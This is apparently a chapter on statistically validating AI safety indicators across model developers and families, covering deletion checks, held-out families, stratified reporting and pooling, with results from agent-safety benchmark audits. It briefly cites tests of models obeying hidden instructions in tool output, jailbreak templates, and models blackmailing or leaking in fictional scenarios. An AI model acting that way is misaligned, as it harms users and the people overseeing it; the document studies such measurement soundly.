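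Each model counts as one observation in these figures. Ren and colleagues chose varied models so that no single architecture would dominate, and they analysed base and chat models separately. But the main text doesn't group models by developer or report any correlation with a developer's models removed.

Removing a developer probably matters little for the strongest correlations. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval for the TruthfulQA correlation would run from 0.62 to 0.91. If they carried only as much information as ten independent models, it would run from 0.37 to 0.95, which is still clearly positive. The jailbreak correlation is less secure, because its interval includes zero even if all 26 models are independent. Resistance to jailbreaks also depends on each developer's safety training, so removing a developer could plausibly change that correlation.

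### Deleting a developer and predicting one

In a deletion check, the analyst removes one developer's models, recomputes the correlation using only the remaining models, and repeats this for every developer. The check shows whether the published correlation depends on any one developer's models.

Leave-one-family-out validation, by contrast, uses the removed models as the test, and its result is a prediction error.

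A correlation can stay positive when any one family is removed and still not help predict results for a new family. In the panel of twelve invented models, deleting family A or D lowers the rank correlation from 0.78 to 0.47, and deleting B or C raises it to 0.95. Yet both prediction rules did worse than the baseline when whole families were withheld.

A deletion check is more informative when a correlation fails it than when it passes. If removing one developer's models changes the correlation's sign, there is little reason to expect the same relation in a new developer's models.

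### Four agent-safety benchmarks

In their 2026 audit, Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran AgentHarm; R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether they are unsafe; and InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker hid in a tool's output. Eighteen models from eight developers had valid results on all three. Wang and colleagues also ran AgentDojo, another test of hidden instructions, but on only five models.

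The three benchmarks rank these models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score but the worst R-Judge specificity, which is the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless. Wang and colleagues expected disagreement because the benchmarks measure different behaviour, so it doesn't invalidate any of them. However, a customer who switched benchmarks could choose a different model.

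The correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 in seven models and +0.02 in 18. Removing one developer at a time from the larger set gives correlations from −0.22, without OpenAI's six models, to +0.39, without Meta's three Llama models. The Llama models have the three lowest published specificity scores, and two of them are among the three safest on AgentHarm, so including them lowers the correlation considerably. Neither the trade-off found in seven models nor the absence of a relation in 18 is a stable finding.

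Other correlations in the audit hold up better. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge exams, MMLU and GPQA. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on harmless records and its accuracy on unsafe records.

| Measurements compared | Models (developers) | Correlation | Range with one developer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm | 18 (8) | +0.02 | −0.22 to +0.39 |
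| R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent | 21 (9) | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.48 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 (8) | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 20 (9) | +0.16 | +0.04 to +0.32 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy and MMLU | 20 (9) | +0.71 | +0.66 to +0.82 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy and GPQA | 20 (9) | +0.49 | +0.42 to +0.67 |

Deleting each developer's models in turn can't reveal a fault that affects all developers' models alike, such as a problem with the scoring formula. R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can tell some unsafe records from harmless ones.

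Wang and colleagues did not use these relations to predict scores for a withheld developer's models, but the scores they published for the 18 models make this possible. The next table shows R-Judge balanced accuracy predicted from GPQA with a straight line, with one developer withheld at a time. The GPQA scores are the developers' own figures. The baseline prediction is the average balanced accuracy of the other developers' models.

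| Withheld developer (models) | Mean error using GPQA | Mean error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (6) | 0.063 | 0.088 |
| Meta (3) | 0.125 | 0.153 |
| Mistral AI (3) | 0.077 | 0.029 |
| Amazon (2) | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Anthropic (1) | 0.129 | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek (1) | 0.126 | 0.168 |
| Google (1) | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| Alibaba (1) | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Mean, each developer counting equally | 0.079 | 0.100 |

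Using GPQA scores reduces the average prediction error by about a fifth. The scores improve predictions for five developers, make no difference for Alibaba, and make predictions worse for Amazon and Mistral AI, whose models judge the records better than their GPQA scores suggest. The deletion range of +0.42 to +0.67 does not show these differences between developers. Even the average improvement is uncertain, because there are only eight developers and four of them have just one model each.

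### AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks

The strongest adjusted association in the audit is between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test of 50 forbidden requests, each presented with three published jailbreak templates. Across 19 models, the correlation is +0.72 after adjusting for capability. When Wang and colleagues randomly shuffled the models' adjusted jailbreak results, a correlation this strong almost never appeared (p = 0.0005). This shuffling treats the 19 models as independent, although they come from only eight developers.

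Resampling whole developers gives a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97, which is so wide that AgentHarm could account for anywhere from about 3% to about 94% of the variation in the adjusted jailbreak ranking. Wang and colleagues tested nine combinations of a benchmark and an outside outcome in this way, and this is the only one whose interval excludes zero.

The two tests agree partly because both score compliance with harmful requests. Seven language models from different developers all classified both tests as "harm blocking" based on neutral descriptions. OpenAI models also grade both tests, which could add to the agreement. This effect seems minor, because the correlation was still +0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by a Google model.

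AgentHarm was much less closely related to whether models avoided blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios, with an adjusted correlation of +0.13. The two correlations differ by 0.59, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.10 when resampling single models. The lower limit falls to zero when resampling developers instead. The evidence therefore supports using AgentHarm as an indicator of harmful compliance in other settings, but not of misbehaviour that no user asked for.

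Missing data weaken even the first claim. Cohere's Command R and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B have no valid AgentHarm score because neither has an eligible run with tools. Wang and colleagues tried every combination of scores for the two models, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. It was lowest when both models scored 0.90. The correlation depends only on ranks and the best real score is 0.89, so a score of 0.90 ranks both models as safer than every other model in the panel.

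In that case, the developer-resampled interval runs from −0.22 to +0.90 and includes zero. High scores for these two models are plausible because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, and a model that struggles with tools will often fail. The +0.72 correlation therefore applies only to models that can complete the benchmark's tool runs.

### A larger panel of 41 models

Among the 20 models with both results, capability correlated positively with success at customer-service tasks (+0.60) and negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaking (−0.41). The difference of about 1.0 between these correlations is among the audit's most stable results. It stayed between 0.90 and 1.16 whichever developer's models Wang and colleagues removed.

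They then added 20 newer models, for a total of 41 models from 12 developers. They excluded one new model from the blackmail and leaking results because too many of its answers were truncated. The correlation between capability and what they call avoiding misalignment went from −0.44 in the original 21 models to −0.16 in 40. Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. They did not rerun the customer-service tasks, so nobody knows whether the large difference between the two correlations would have held. But the misalignment correlation looks much weaker in the new models than a reader might have expected from the deletion check.

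The shift of +0.27 could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.25 to +0.78. A different mix of developers is a less likely explanation. When Wang and colleagues drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel, with the same number from each developer as in the original, the median correlation was −0.17. The larger panel contains the original models, so it is not an independent test. Before the second of two rounds of additions, Wang and colleagues predicted a correlation between −0.20 and +0.25, with an interval that excluded −0.44. The estimate fell within the predicted range, but its interval ran from −0.54 to +0.22 and so did not exclude −0.44.

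Capability's correlation with jailbreak safety also rose, from +0.08 to +0.34, and the interval for the change again includes zero. Ren and colleagues found negative correlations, from −0.28 to −0.43, for three kinds of jailbreak in the 2024 panel. The tests and capability measures differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that capability has one fixed relation to jailbreak safety.

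Six developers had at least four models each, which is enough to compute a correlation within each developer.

| Developer | Models | Capability and avoiding misalignment | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Alibaba | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral AI | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
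| Mean, weighted by number of models | 30 | −0.14 | +0.26 |

Almost none of the six developers has a correlation close to the averages of −0.14 and +0.26, but the individual correlations are too noisy to establish that the relation really differs between developers. With four models, even a perfectly reversed ranking like Mistral AI's has a two-sided p-value of 0.083.

Developers differ more clearly in their models' level of safety. o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar capability but scored 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19 for avoiding misalignment. Among the seven developers with at least three models, differences between developers account for 51% of the variation in the misalignment ranking after adjusting for capability, and 67% in the jailbreak ranking.

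Wang and colleagues call these figures descriptions of a fixed set of 12 developers and decline to attach a p-value to them. The usual test would shuffle the developers' names among the models and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. This assumes that any model could equally well have carried any developer's name, an assumption they reject for their panel. They also didn't draw the developers at random from a larger population, and they planned each stage after seeing the results of the one before. Deleting or resampling developers shows how much a result depends on particular developers in the set, but not how similar a thirteenth would be to the other 12.

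### Capability and forecasting

Merrill and colleagues studied forecasting, which isn't a safety property, but their checks for related models are unusually thorough. Models read a report on a simulated strategy game and predicted quantities such as a nation's treasury or population several steps ahead. Each forecast assigned probabilities to a range of values, and the scoring rule penalised probability placed far from the true outcome. Across 28 models from seven developers, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts (correlation −0.42, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The more capable models tended to predict that growth would continue when it later broke down.

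The correlation was stronger, at −0.51, for four quantities that often fall during a game. Adjusting for developer, which compares each model with others from the same company, strengthened it to −0.76, so differences between developers had made the correlation look weaker. Among OpenAI's ten models, it was −0.80.

The other checks use all six quantities in the game. Merrill and colleagues repeated these checks on forecasts of measles cases in American states before the vaccine.

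| Models included | Number of models | Game forecasts | Measles forecasts, 16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | −0.42 | −0.40 |
| All except one developer's (range) | 18 to 27 | −0.53 to −0.35 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
| Most capable model from each developer | 7 | −0.54 | −0.86 |
| Most capable model from each release lineage | 16 | −0.68 | −0.53 |
| Least capable model from each release lineage | 16 | −0.55 | −0.32 |

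Removing a developer never changes the sign of the correlation in either domain. The weakest correlation, −0.20, comes from removing Mistral AI's three models, two of which are the same checkpoint under different names. These three nearly identical entries forecast measles well for their capability, so they account for about half of the measles correlation.

Keeping one model per developer removes siblings but leaves only seven observations. At that size, the game's correlation of −0.54 isn't statistically significant (p = 0.22). The measles correlation of −0.86 is significant, but its published p-value of 0.014 matches a large-sample approximation that Merrill and colleagues themselves reject for panels this small. Counting the possible orders instead gives p = 0.024.

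Merrill and colleagues also chose one model at random from each release lineage, repeating the draw 10,000 times, and the correlation was negative every time in both domains. The result therefore doesn't depend on which model represents a lineage. However, the draws reuse the same 28 models, so they aren't 10,000 independent confirmations. Keeping one model per lineage also leaves some dependence in the data, because the 16 lineages come from only seven developers.

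These checks are good evidence that neither one company nor duplicate models produced the negative correlation. They don't measure how well capability would predict the forecasting error of an eighth developer's model, because Merrill and colleagues never fitted a rule to six developers and tested it on the seventh. The result also depends heavily on the scoring rule. When they scored the same forecasts only on whether a quantity would exceed a threshold, the correlation for the four volatile quantities went from −0.51 to +0.50, a reversal that removing a developer had never caused.

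### Imagination and hallucination

A panel with more developers can still depend on a few of them. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 79 models from 18 developers on the same 80 creative tasks. It scored each answer for imagination that the task allowed and for invented content that the task did not allow. Neither score measures a safety property. OpenAI, xAI, Google and Alibaba supplied 45 of the models, and six developers supplied one each.

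Tang and colleagues compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination under three scoring methods, for 189 correlations in total. Twenty-three passed their significance tests, and 22 of those were negative, so more imaginative models tended to invent less unsupported content. They then removed each developer's models in turn and counted how many of the 23 correlations still passed.

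| Scoring method | Significant correlations in the full panel | Share still significant after deleting one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 6 | 17% to 100% |
| Imagination multiplied by a check that the task allowed it | 10 | 70% to 100% |
| Scores further adjusted for the other measure | 7 | 86% to 100% |

In the worst case for the raw scores, only one of the six correlations stayed significant. Tang and colleagues attribute such losses to the removal of a large developer and base no claim on the raw scores alone. The share that stays significant is a crude measure, because a smaller panel can make a correlation lose significance even if its strength doesn't change. But a rough calculation suggests that the smaller panel left after removing OpenAI's 18 models would by itself make only about two of the six lose significance, so at least some of the correlations probably became weaker.

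The other two methods look much more stable, but their formulas may contribute to this. The third method subtracts a multiple of a model's hallucination score from its imagination score. If that multiple is positive, the subtraction lowers the correlation between the two for every developer. The correlation between imagination and hallucination was −0.41 for the automatic scores, but only −0.14 for human ratings of the same answers, with an interval that includes zero.

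Tang and colleagues also found a negative correlation within each of the 55 tasks that had enough variation to test. This is good evidence that a few unusual tasks didn't produce the result. But the same 79 models, from 18 developers, did all 55 tasks, so the consistency across tasks doesn't show whether the correlation would hold for models from another developer. Leave-one-family-out validation, with each developer as a family, would test that.

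## Reporting results by type of model

A single result for a whole panel of models can hide the models on which an indicator fails, so a validation report should also give results for each type of model. A type, or stratum, can be a family, a size range, an architecture or a training recipe. Reporting results by type differs from withholding a type and predicting its results, and an indicator can do well on either test and fail the other.

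### Stratifying and holding out

The analyst stratifies by computing the result separately for each type of model. The analyst may have used those same models to fit the prediction rule, so a good stratified result is only weak evidence about types missing from the panel. In a hold-out, the analyst predicts one type using a rule fitted only to the others.

An indicator can separate safe from unsafe models perfectly within each type and still fail when one type is held out. Suppose type A has safe models with indicator values of 1 and 2 and unsafe models with values of 3 and 4, while type B has safe models at 11 and 12 and unsafe models at 13 and 14. The AUROC within each type is 1. But a threshold of 2.5, fitted to type A, flags all four type B models as unsafe, and a threshold of 12.5, fitted to type B, passes all four type A models as safe. Either threshold classifies only two of the four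 withheld models correctly. The AUROC for the withheld type would not show this failure, because it depends only on the order of the scores within that type. If people will use the indicator with a fixed threshold, the report should also give the accuracy for each type.

An indicator can also have high, stable accuracy across withheld laboratories and still fail on one type of model. Suppose three laboratories each have eight ordinary chat models and two models that reason at length before they answer. The indicator is right about every chat model and wrong about every reasoning model, whichever laboratory the analyst withholds. Its accuracy is 80% for each withheld laboratory, but stratifying the same predictions by type gives 100% for the 24 chat models and 0% for the six reasoning models. Withholding laboratories can't expose this failure by itself, because every fold contains the same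 mixture of the two types, so the analyst also has to break down the predictions by type.

### Four withheld families

The next example is also invented. A panel has 40 models in four families, and each model attempts 50 tasks. Each attempt is one case and is either safe or unsafe. The indicator is a risk score computed from readings inside the network just before the model acts. The analyst withholds each family in turn, fits the score on the other three, and computes the AUROC over the withheld family's cases.

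| Withheld family | Models | Cases | Unsafe cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1,000 | 140 | 0.90 |
| B | 12 | 600 | 90 | 0.85 |
| C | 6 | 300 | 40 | 0.80 |
| D | 2 | 100 | 10 | 0.55 |

If the unit of observation were the model, family D would have at most one pair of a safe and an unsafe model, so its AUROC could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The mean AUROC is 0.85 when each family is weighted by its number of models and 0.78 when all families are weighted equally. The model-weighted mean describes the typical model in this panel, so it suits a user who will choose from roughly the same mixture. The equal-family mean is closer to what an auditor needs for an unknown laboratory, because a new family is as likely to resemble D as A. Its drawback is that the two models in D count for as much as the 20 in A. Since neither mean is right for every reader, the report should give both and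 state the weights.

Neither mean shows how much the next family might differ. If the four results are draws from one normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the 95% prediction interval for one more family is

*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*G*),

where *G* is the number of families and *t* comes from the t-distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom. Here *m* is 0.775, *s* is 0.155 and *t* is 3.18, so the interval runs from 0.22 to 1.33. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so in practice the interval covers everything from 0.22 up to the maximum. The analyst can keep it within bounds by converting each AUROC to log-odds first, which gives 0.16 to 0.99. Either way, the interval includes 0.5, the value for a useless indicator.

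A confidence interval for the mean, *m* ± *t* × *s*/√*G*, describes the uncertainty about the average over all families of this kind. Here it is 0.53 to 1.02. With 100 families and the same spread, it would shrink to ±0.03, but the prediction interval would still be ±0.31, because adding families doesn't make them more alike. A developer deciding whether the indicator helps on average can use the confidence interval, but an auditor assessing one new model family needs the prediction interval.

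The low end is 0.22 mostly because four families are too few to estimate the spread well, even though they contain 40 models and 2,000 cases. It shouldn't be taken as a forecast that the indicator might rank cases backwards. Without Family D, the mean would be 0.85 and the prediction interval would start at 0.60, so an analyst who decided after seeing the results that two models were too few to report would make the indicator look much better. A minimum stratum size is reasonable, but the analyst has to set it before seeing the outcomes and list the strata that fall below it.

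### An average dominated by two families

The choice of weights makes a large difference in a published hold-out. *MODELLENS* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends models for a new dataset without running them. The system learns from public leaderboards and from descriptions of the models and datasets, and it ranks models by capability, not safety. To test it on unfamiliar families, the researchers removed 13 well-known families (4,943 models) from the training data and compared this version with one trained on every family.

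They removed all 13 at once, so this is a harder test than leave-one-family-out validation. When the system ranks Llama models, for example, it has seen no Llama, Qwen or Mistral models. NDCG@10, the measure in the table, scores the top ten places of a predicted ranking, with 1 for a perfect result. The second column counts the ranking tasks that include at least one model from that family, so the same task can be counted in several rows. The scores are averages over only those tasks with at least ten candidate models.

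| Family | Ranking tasks | Trained without the 13 families | Trained on all families | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 8,404 | 0.737 | 0.735 | +0.001 |
| Granite | 11,654 | 0.751 | 0.764 | −0.013 |
| Phi | 1,501 | 0.799 | 0.870 | −0.071 |
| Llama | 2,277 | 0.786 | 0.870 | −0.084 |
| Mistral | 5,103 | 0.758 | 0.846 | −0.088 |
| Qwen | 3,262 | 0.680 | 0.805 | −0.125 |
| Gemma | 2,725 | 0.642 | 0.783 | −0.141 |
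| DeepSeek | 253 | 0.607 | 0.775 | −0.168 |

The other five families lost between 0.07 and 0.16. Over all the tasks with at least ten candidates, the average loss was only 0.037, which Cai, Mo and colleagues describe as relatively small. But the two families that lost almost nothing appear in many of the 19,850 tasks in the whole test, Granite in more than half and Yi in about two fifths. Counting the 13 families equally gives an average loss of 0.090. Cai, Mo and colleagues suggest that Yi and Granite resemble older models still in the training data, while DeepSeek, OLMo, Gemma and Qwen introduced changes that the older models lack. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

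The results also depend on the measure. A rank correlation over the complete lists fell from 0.16 to −0.08, so without the 13 families the system did not help order the full set of candidates. Cai, Mo and colleagues argue that a short list of good candidates matters more to someone choosing a model. That is fair for a recommendation system, but for a safety screen, the bottom of the ranking may matter at least as much as the top.

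The same study also stratifies by kind of task, using 609 datasets that the system had never seen. The rank correlation ranges from 0.83 for speech recognition to 0.50 for reranking search results in a table that omits kinds of task with fewer than eight datasets. The pooled correlation for all 609 datasets is 0.745. Weighting each dataset equally gives only 0.69 for the 583 datasets in the table, and even perfect scores on the 26 omitted ones would raise this only to 0.71. The difference may come from giving less weight to datasets with many candidate models, which an appendix mentions. Stating the weights beside the pooled figure would have made clear how it was calculated.

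### Strata with too little variation

If a stratum has only safe models, its AUROC is undefined, and the panel contains no evidence about whether the indicator can detect an unsafe model of that type. Leaving the stratum out of the table or entering it as a success hides this lack of evidence.

When a stratum has no unsafe models, the analyst can still report how many safe models the indicator wrongly flags at the fixed threshold, and an upper bound on the true rate of unsafe models of that type. If all 12 models in a stratum are safe, and they are independent, that bound is 22% at the 95% confidence level. Strata with very few unsafe models are nearly as uninformative. With one unsafe model and four safe ones, the AUROC is based on only four unsafe-safe pairs, so swapping the unsafe model with an adjacent safe one in the ranking changes it by 0.25.

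Narrow ranges cause a subtler problem for correlations. Suppose that one straight line relates the indicator to the safety property in every model, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. If the correlation over the whole panel is *r*, the correlation in a stratum is

*ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²),

where *u* is the standard deviation of the indicator in the stratum divided by its standard deviation in the panel. With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.25, the correlation in the stratum is 0.32. The relation is exactly the same, but it looks much weaker because the models in the stratum are so alike. This could easily happen with the latest models from careful developers, nearly all of which refuse the requests in an older benchmark.

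The slope and the typical error in the original units don't shrink in this way, so the analyst should report them with the correlation, along with the range of indicator values in each stratum. If the slope and error match those of the other strata, the low correlation is no evidence that the relation no longer holds. The low correlation still matters to anyone ranking models within that stratum, because an indicator with a correlation of 0.32 among the models under consideration won't help a customer much in choosing between them.

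### Many subgroups and late definitions

Splitting a panel by developer, size, architecture and recipe soon produces dozens of small groups. If an analyst tests a useless indicator in 20 independent subgroups at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false success is 64%. The Holm correction, a simple remedy, multiplies the smallest of *k* p-values by *k*, the next by *k* − 1 and so on, then raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

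In safety work, I would apply this correction to claims that the indicator succeeds in a subgroup, but I would be much more reluctant to use it to dismiss a failure. A correction makes it harder for any result to reach significance, including worrying ones. When the indicator seems to fail in a small stratum, it is worth collecting more data there, even if chance could explain the failure.

A result that is significant in one stratum but not in another is also weak evidence that the two strata differ, because the second may just have fewer cases. It is better to test the difference directly. In the invented example, D's AUROC is 0.35 below A's, which is about 3.5 standard errors if all the cases are independent. D's 100 cases come from two models, so they aren't independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

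Types that an analyst defines after seeing the results are harder to correct for. Suppose an indicator is right about 14 of 20 models, and the analyst notices that five of the six failures, and none of the other models, have a very long context window. Excluding the long-context models raises the accuracy from 70% to 93%. The indicator may fail on them for a real reason, but an analyst who records enough attributes will find one that fits most of the failures.

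Trippa, Waldron and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in cancer research in *Bayesian Nonparametric Cross-Study Validation of Prediction Methods*. In that field, a rule fitted to patients in one study often does badly on patients in another. They warn that an analyst who groups studies by looking for good results within each group can easily introduce an optimistic bias. Their method also infers the groups from the results, but it allows for chance variation. In 500 simulations with nine studies in three true groups, the inferred grouping differed from the true one by an average of 1.6 moves, each shifting one study to a different group.

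Groups inferred in this way do not show what causes their members' results to be similar. Trippa and colleagues note that their method would probably group two studies with bad data together because rules fail on both, even if the patients were quite different. For a safety indicator, a type inferred from the results is a hypothesis that needs to be tested on models that were not used to infer it.

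### Partial pooling

An analyst with four noisy family results could report each one separately, or could assume that the families are alike and report only the average. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each family's result towards the average, and moves the noisiest results furthest. In its simplest form, the estimate for a family is

*w* × (family's own result) + (1 − *w*) × (average of all families), with *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *e*²),

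where *τ* is the standard deviation of the true results between families and *e* is the standard error of this family's result. If the families truly differ a lot, *w* is close to 1 and the result hardly moves. If the result is very noisy, *w* is close to 0.

The case for pooling is that extreme results from small families are often partly luck. In Trippa and colleagues' simulations, pooled estimates were closer to the truth on average than raw ones for every pair of fitting and testing studies.

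The objection to pooling is that it can hide a family in which the indicator fails. Family D's AUROC of 0.55 is based on ten unsafe cases and has a standard error of about 0.10, even if all its cases are independent. The table shows the pooled estimate under two assumptions about how much AUROC varies between families, treating the average of 0.775 as known.

| Assumed spread between families (*τ*) | Weight on D's own result | Pooled estimate for D | 95% range |
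|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.46 to 0.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.82 |

If the analyst assumes the smaller spread, the indicator appears to work fairly well on a family where it did little better than guessing, and the range excludes the observed result. Four families are too few to estimate the spread well, so the analyst's assumption could determine whether anybody notices the indicator's poor performance on that family.

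Trippa and colleagues report a case in which averaging results across studies would have misled people, because the average would not have described any of the studies properly. They fitted rules for predicting lung cancer survival to data from a study of 299 patients, then tested the rules on three other studies. The rules did much better in one of these than in the other two, where they failed to predict survival and got worse with more training data.

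Defenders of partial pooling can reply that the data should determine how much to pool. The observed spread in the invented example is 0.155, which favours the first row of the table, and the range in that row still includes 0.5. A more flexible method can also pool only among families that behave alike. In the lung cancer data, Trippa and colleagues' method separated the two studies on which the rules failed into their own group. But it had data from hundreds of patients, and a panel with one odd family of two models gives such a method very little data.

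I think the reply succeeds if the report gives the raw result next to the pooled one, and gives the pooled result for several values of *τ*. The pooled figure is then the better estimate of how the indicator performs in D, and readers can still see a possible failure in the raw figure. The decision to trust the indicator in D shouldn't depend on the pooled figure alone, because most of the evidence that raises that figure comes from other families.

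### What a validation report should contain

A reader should be able to recompute the pooled figure, see where the indicator failed, and tell which choices the analyst made in advance. That requires:

- the roster of models, with exact versions, developers, base weights and known teachers, and the rule that sorts them into families;
- the number of models and the number of safe and unsafe cases in each stratum, with the range of indicator values;
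- the result for every withheld family, including failures and results that the analyst couldn't compute;
- the pooled figure with its weights, and a prediction interval for a new family;
- what the analyst fixed before seeing the outcomes (families, strata, threshold, minimum stratum size) and what changed afterwards;
- the models to which the claim applies, and the prompts and graders behind the measurements.

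Medicine has a similar checklist for prediction models built on clustered data, such as patients from several hospitals. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains its 19 items. They cover data missing for whole clusters and differences between clusters in how people defined or measured the outcome, both of which reports on model panels could easily omit. In the agent-safety audit, two models had no valid scores, and including them could have changed the main result.

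*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) follows several of these practices. The researchers tested 15 algorithms that predict how individual people will rate a text, such as whether a given person will find it offensive. Across 46 datasets, the algorithms made larger errors for people who often disagreed with others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the error by 0.025 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.033), on a scale where 1 is the square of the full rating range. The researchers had also expected larger errors for people who rated fewer texts, and they reported that they found no significant evidence of this. They applied the Holm correction to the two tests.

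The 15 algorithms belong to six families, one with five members and two with only one. Lowmanstone and colleagues divided each algorithm's weight by the size of its family, so the family of five didn't count five times. They then refitted the analysis six times, leaving out one family each time, and no omission significantly changed either result. They chose refits because six families are too few for a reliable bootstrap, and they label the refits as post hoc.

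These refits are deletion checks, so they show that no single algorithm family produced the finding, but they don't test predictions for a new family. A report on a safety indicator should list deletion checks and predictions for withheld families under separate headings.

### Claims limited to a population

Drug regulators have long accepted indicators for some patients and treatments but not for others. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for a benefit patients would notice, such as avoiding a stroke. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the surrogates it accepts in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. Each row ties a surrogate to a disease, a patient population and a drug mechanism, as these examples show.

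| Disease | Patients | Accepted endpoint | Drug mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis | Postmenopausal women | New fractures of the spine visible on scans | Four listed classes |
| Osteoporosis | Men | Bone mineral density | Three of those classes |
| Acromegaly (excess growth hormone) | Patients whom other treatments don't help | The hormone IGF-1 | Blocks the growth hormone receptor |
| Acromegaly | The same | Growth hormone and IGF-1 | Imitates somatostatin, which suppresses growth hormone |
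| Hypertension | Patients with hypertension | Blood pressure | Any |

The osteoporosis rows limit a claim by population. The FDA accepts bone density, which is easier to measure than fractures, for men only after the drug has reduced fractures in postmenopausal women. The acromegaly rows limit a claim by the drug's mechanism. A drug that blocks the receptor stops growth hormone from acting but doesn't lower its level, so the level can't be used to judge whether the drug works. Similarly, a safety indicator will mislead if a new training recipe suppresses the sign it measures without changing the behaviour.

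*Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) explains some of the design. The FDA uses the label "mechanism agnostic", shown as "Any" above, when drugs with many mechanisms can act on the same disease pathway. It keeps separate tables for adults and children to show which surrogates researchers have explicitly studied in children. The FDA also warns developers not to assume that a surrogate suitable for one drug programme will suit another in a different clinical setting.

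Under the law behind the table, a surrogate that is known to predict benefit can support traditional approval, while one that is only "reasonably likely" to predict it can support accelerated approval, after which the FDA has required confirmatory trials. If those trials fail to show the expected benefit, the FDA stops accepting the surrogate for that use and leaves it out of the table. If an after-the-fact analysis suggests that an indicator works for one type of model, the indicator would fit the "reasonably likely" category until there are results from new models.

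The FDA's table has limits as a precedent. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, reviews suggest that many "validated" surrogates lack sufficient evidence of a link to clinical outcomes. Listing a population beside a surrogate doesn't show that the surrogate is reliable in that population. The table also leaves out the method of measurement, because methods change too quickly to keep the entries current. Leaving it out would be a mistake for language models, because changing the prompt can reverse what an internal reading seems to show.

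For the four invented families, a limited claim might read:

> When we withheld each family in turn, this risk score ranked unsafe cases above safe ones in families A, B and C (38 models, 270 unsafe cases, AUROC 0.80 to 0.90). In family D (2 models, 10 unsafe cases) the AUROC was 0.55, little better than chance. The 95% prediction interval for a new family is 0.22 to 1. We therefore make a claim only for models with the same developers, architectures and training recipes as A, B and C, measured with the same prompts. This claim is provisional because we excluded D after seeing its result and have not yet tested this limit on new models.

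The statement also needs a rule for models that it doesn't cover. An evaluator should establish a new model's developer, architecture and recipe before looking at its score. If any of these falls outside the claim, or the developer won't disclose it, the evaluator must disregard a reassuring score and either test the safety property directly or record the model as unassessed. A worrying score can still justify extra testing, because a false alarm only takes up some time, while a false reassurance could put an unsafe model into use. Each direct test also adds a model to the panel, and once the panel has enough models of one type, the analyst can either extend the claim to that type or exclude the type from it.
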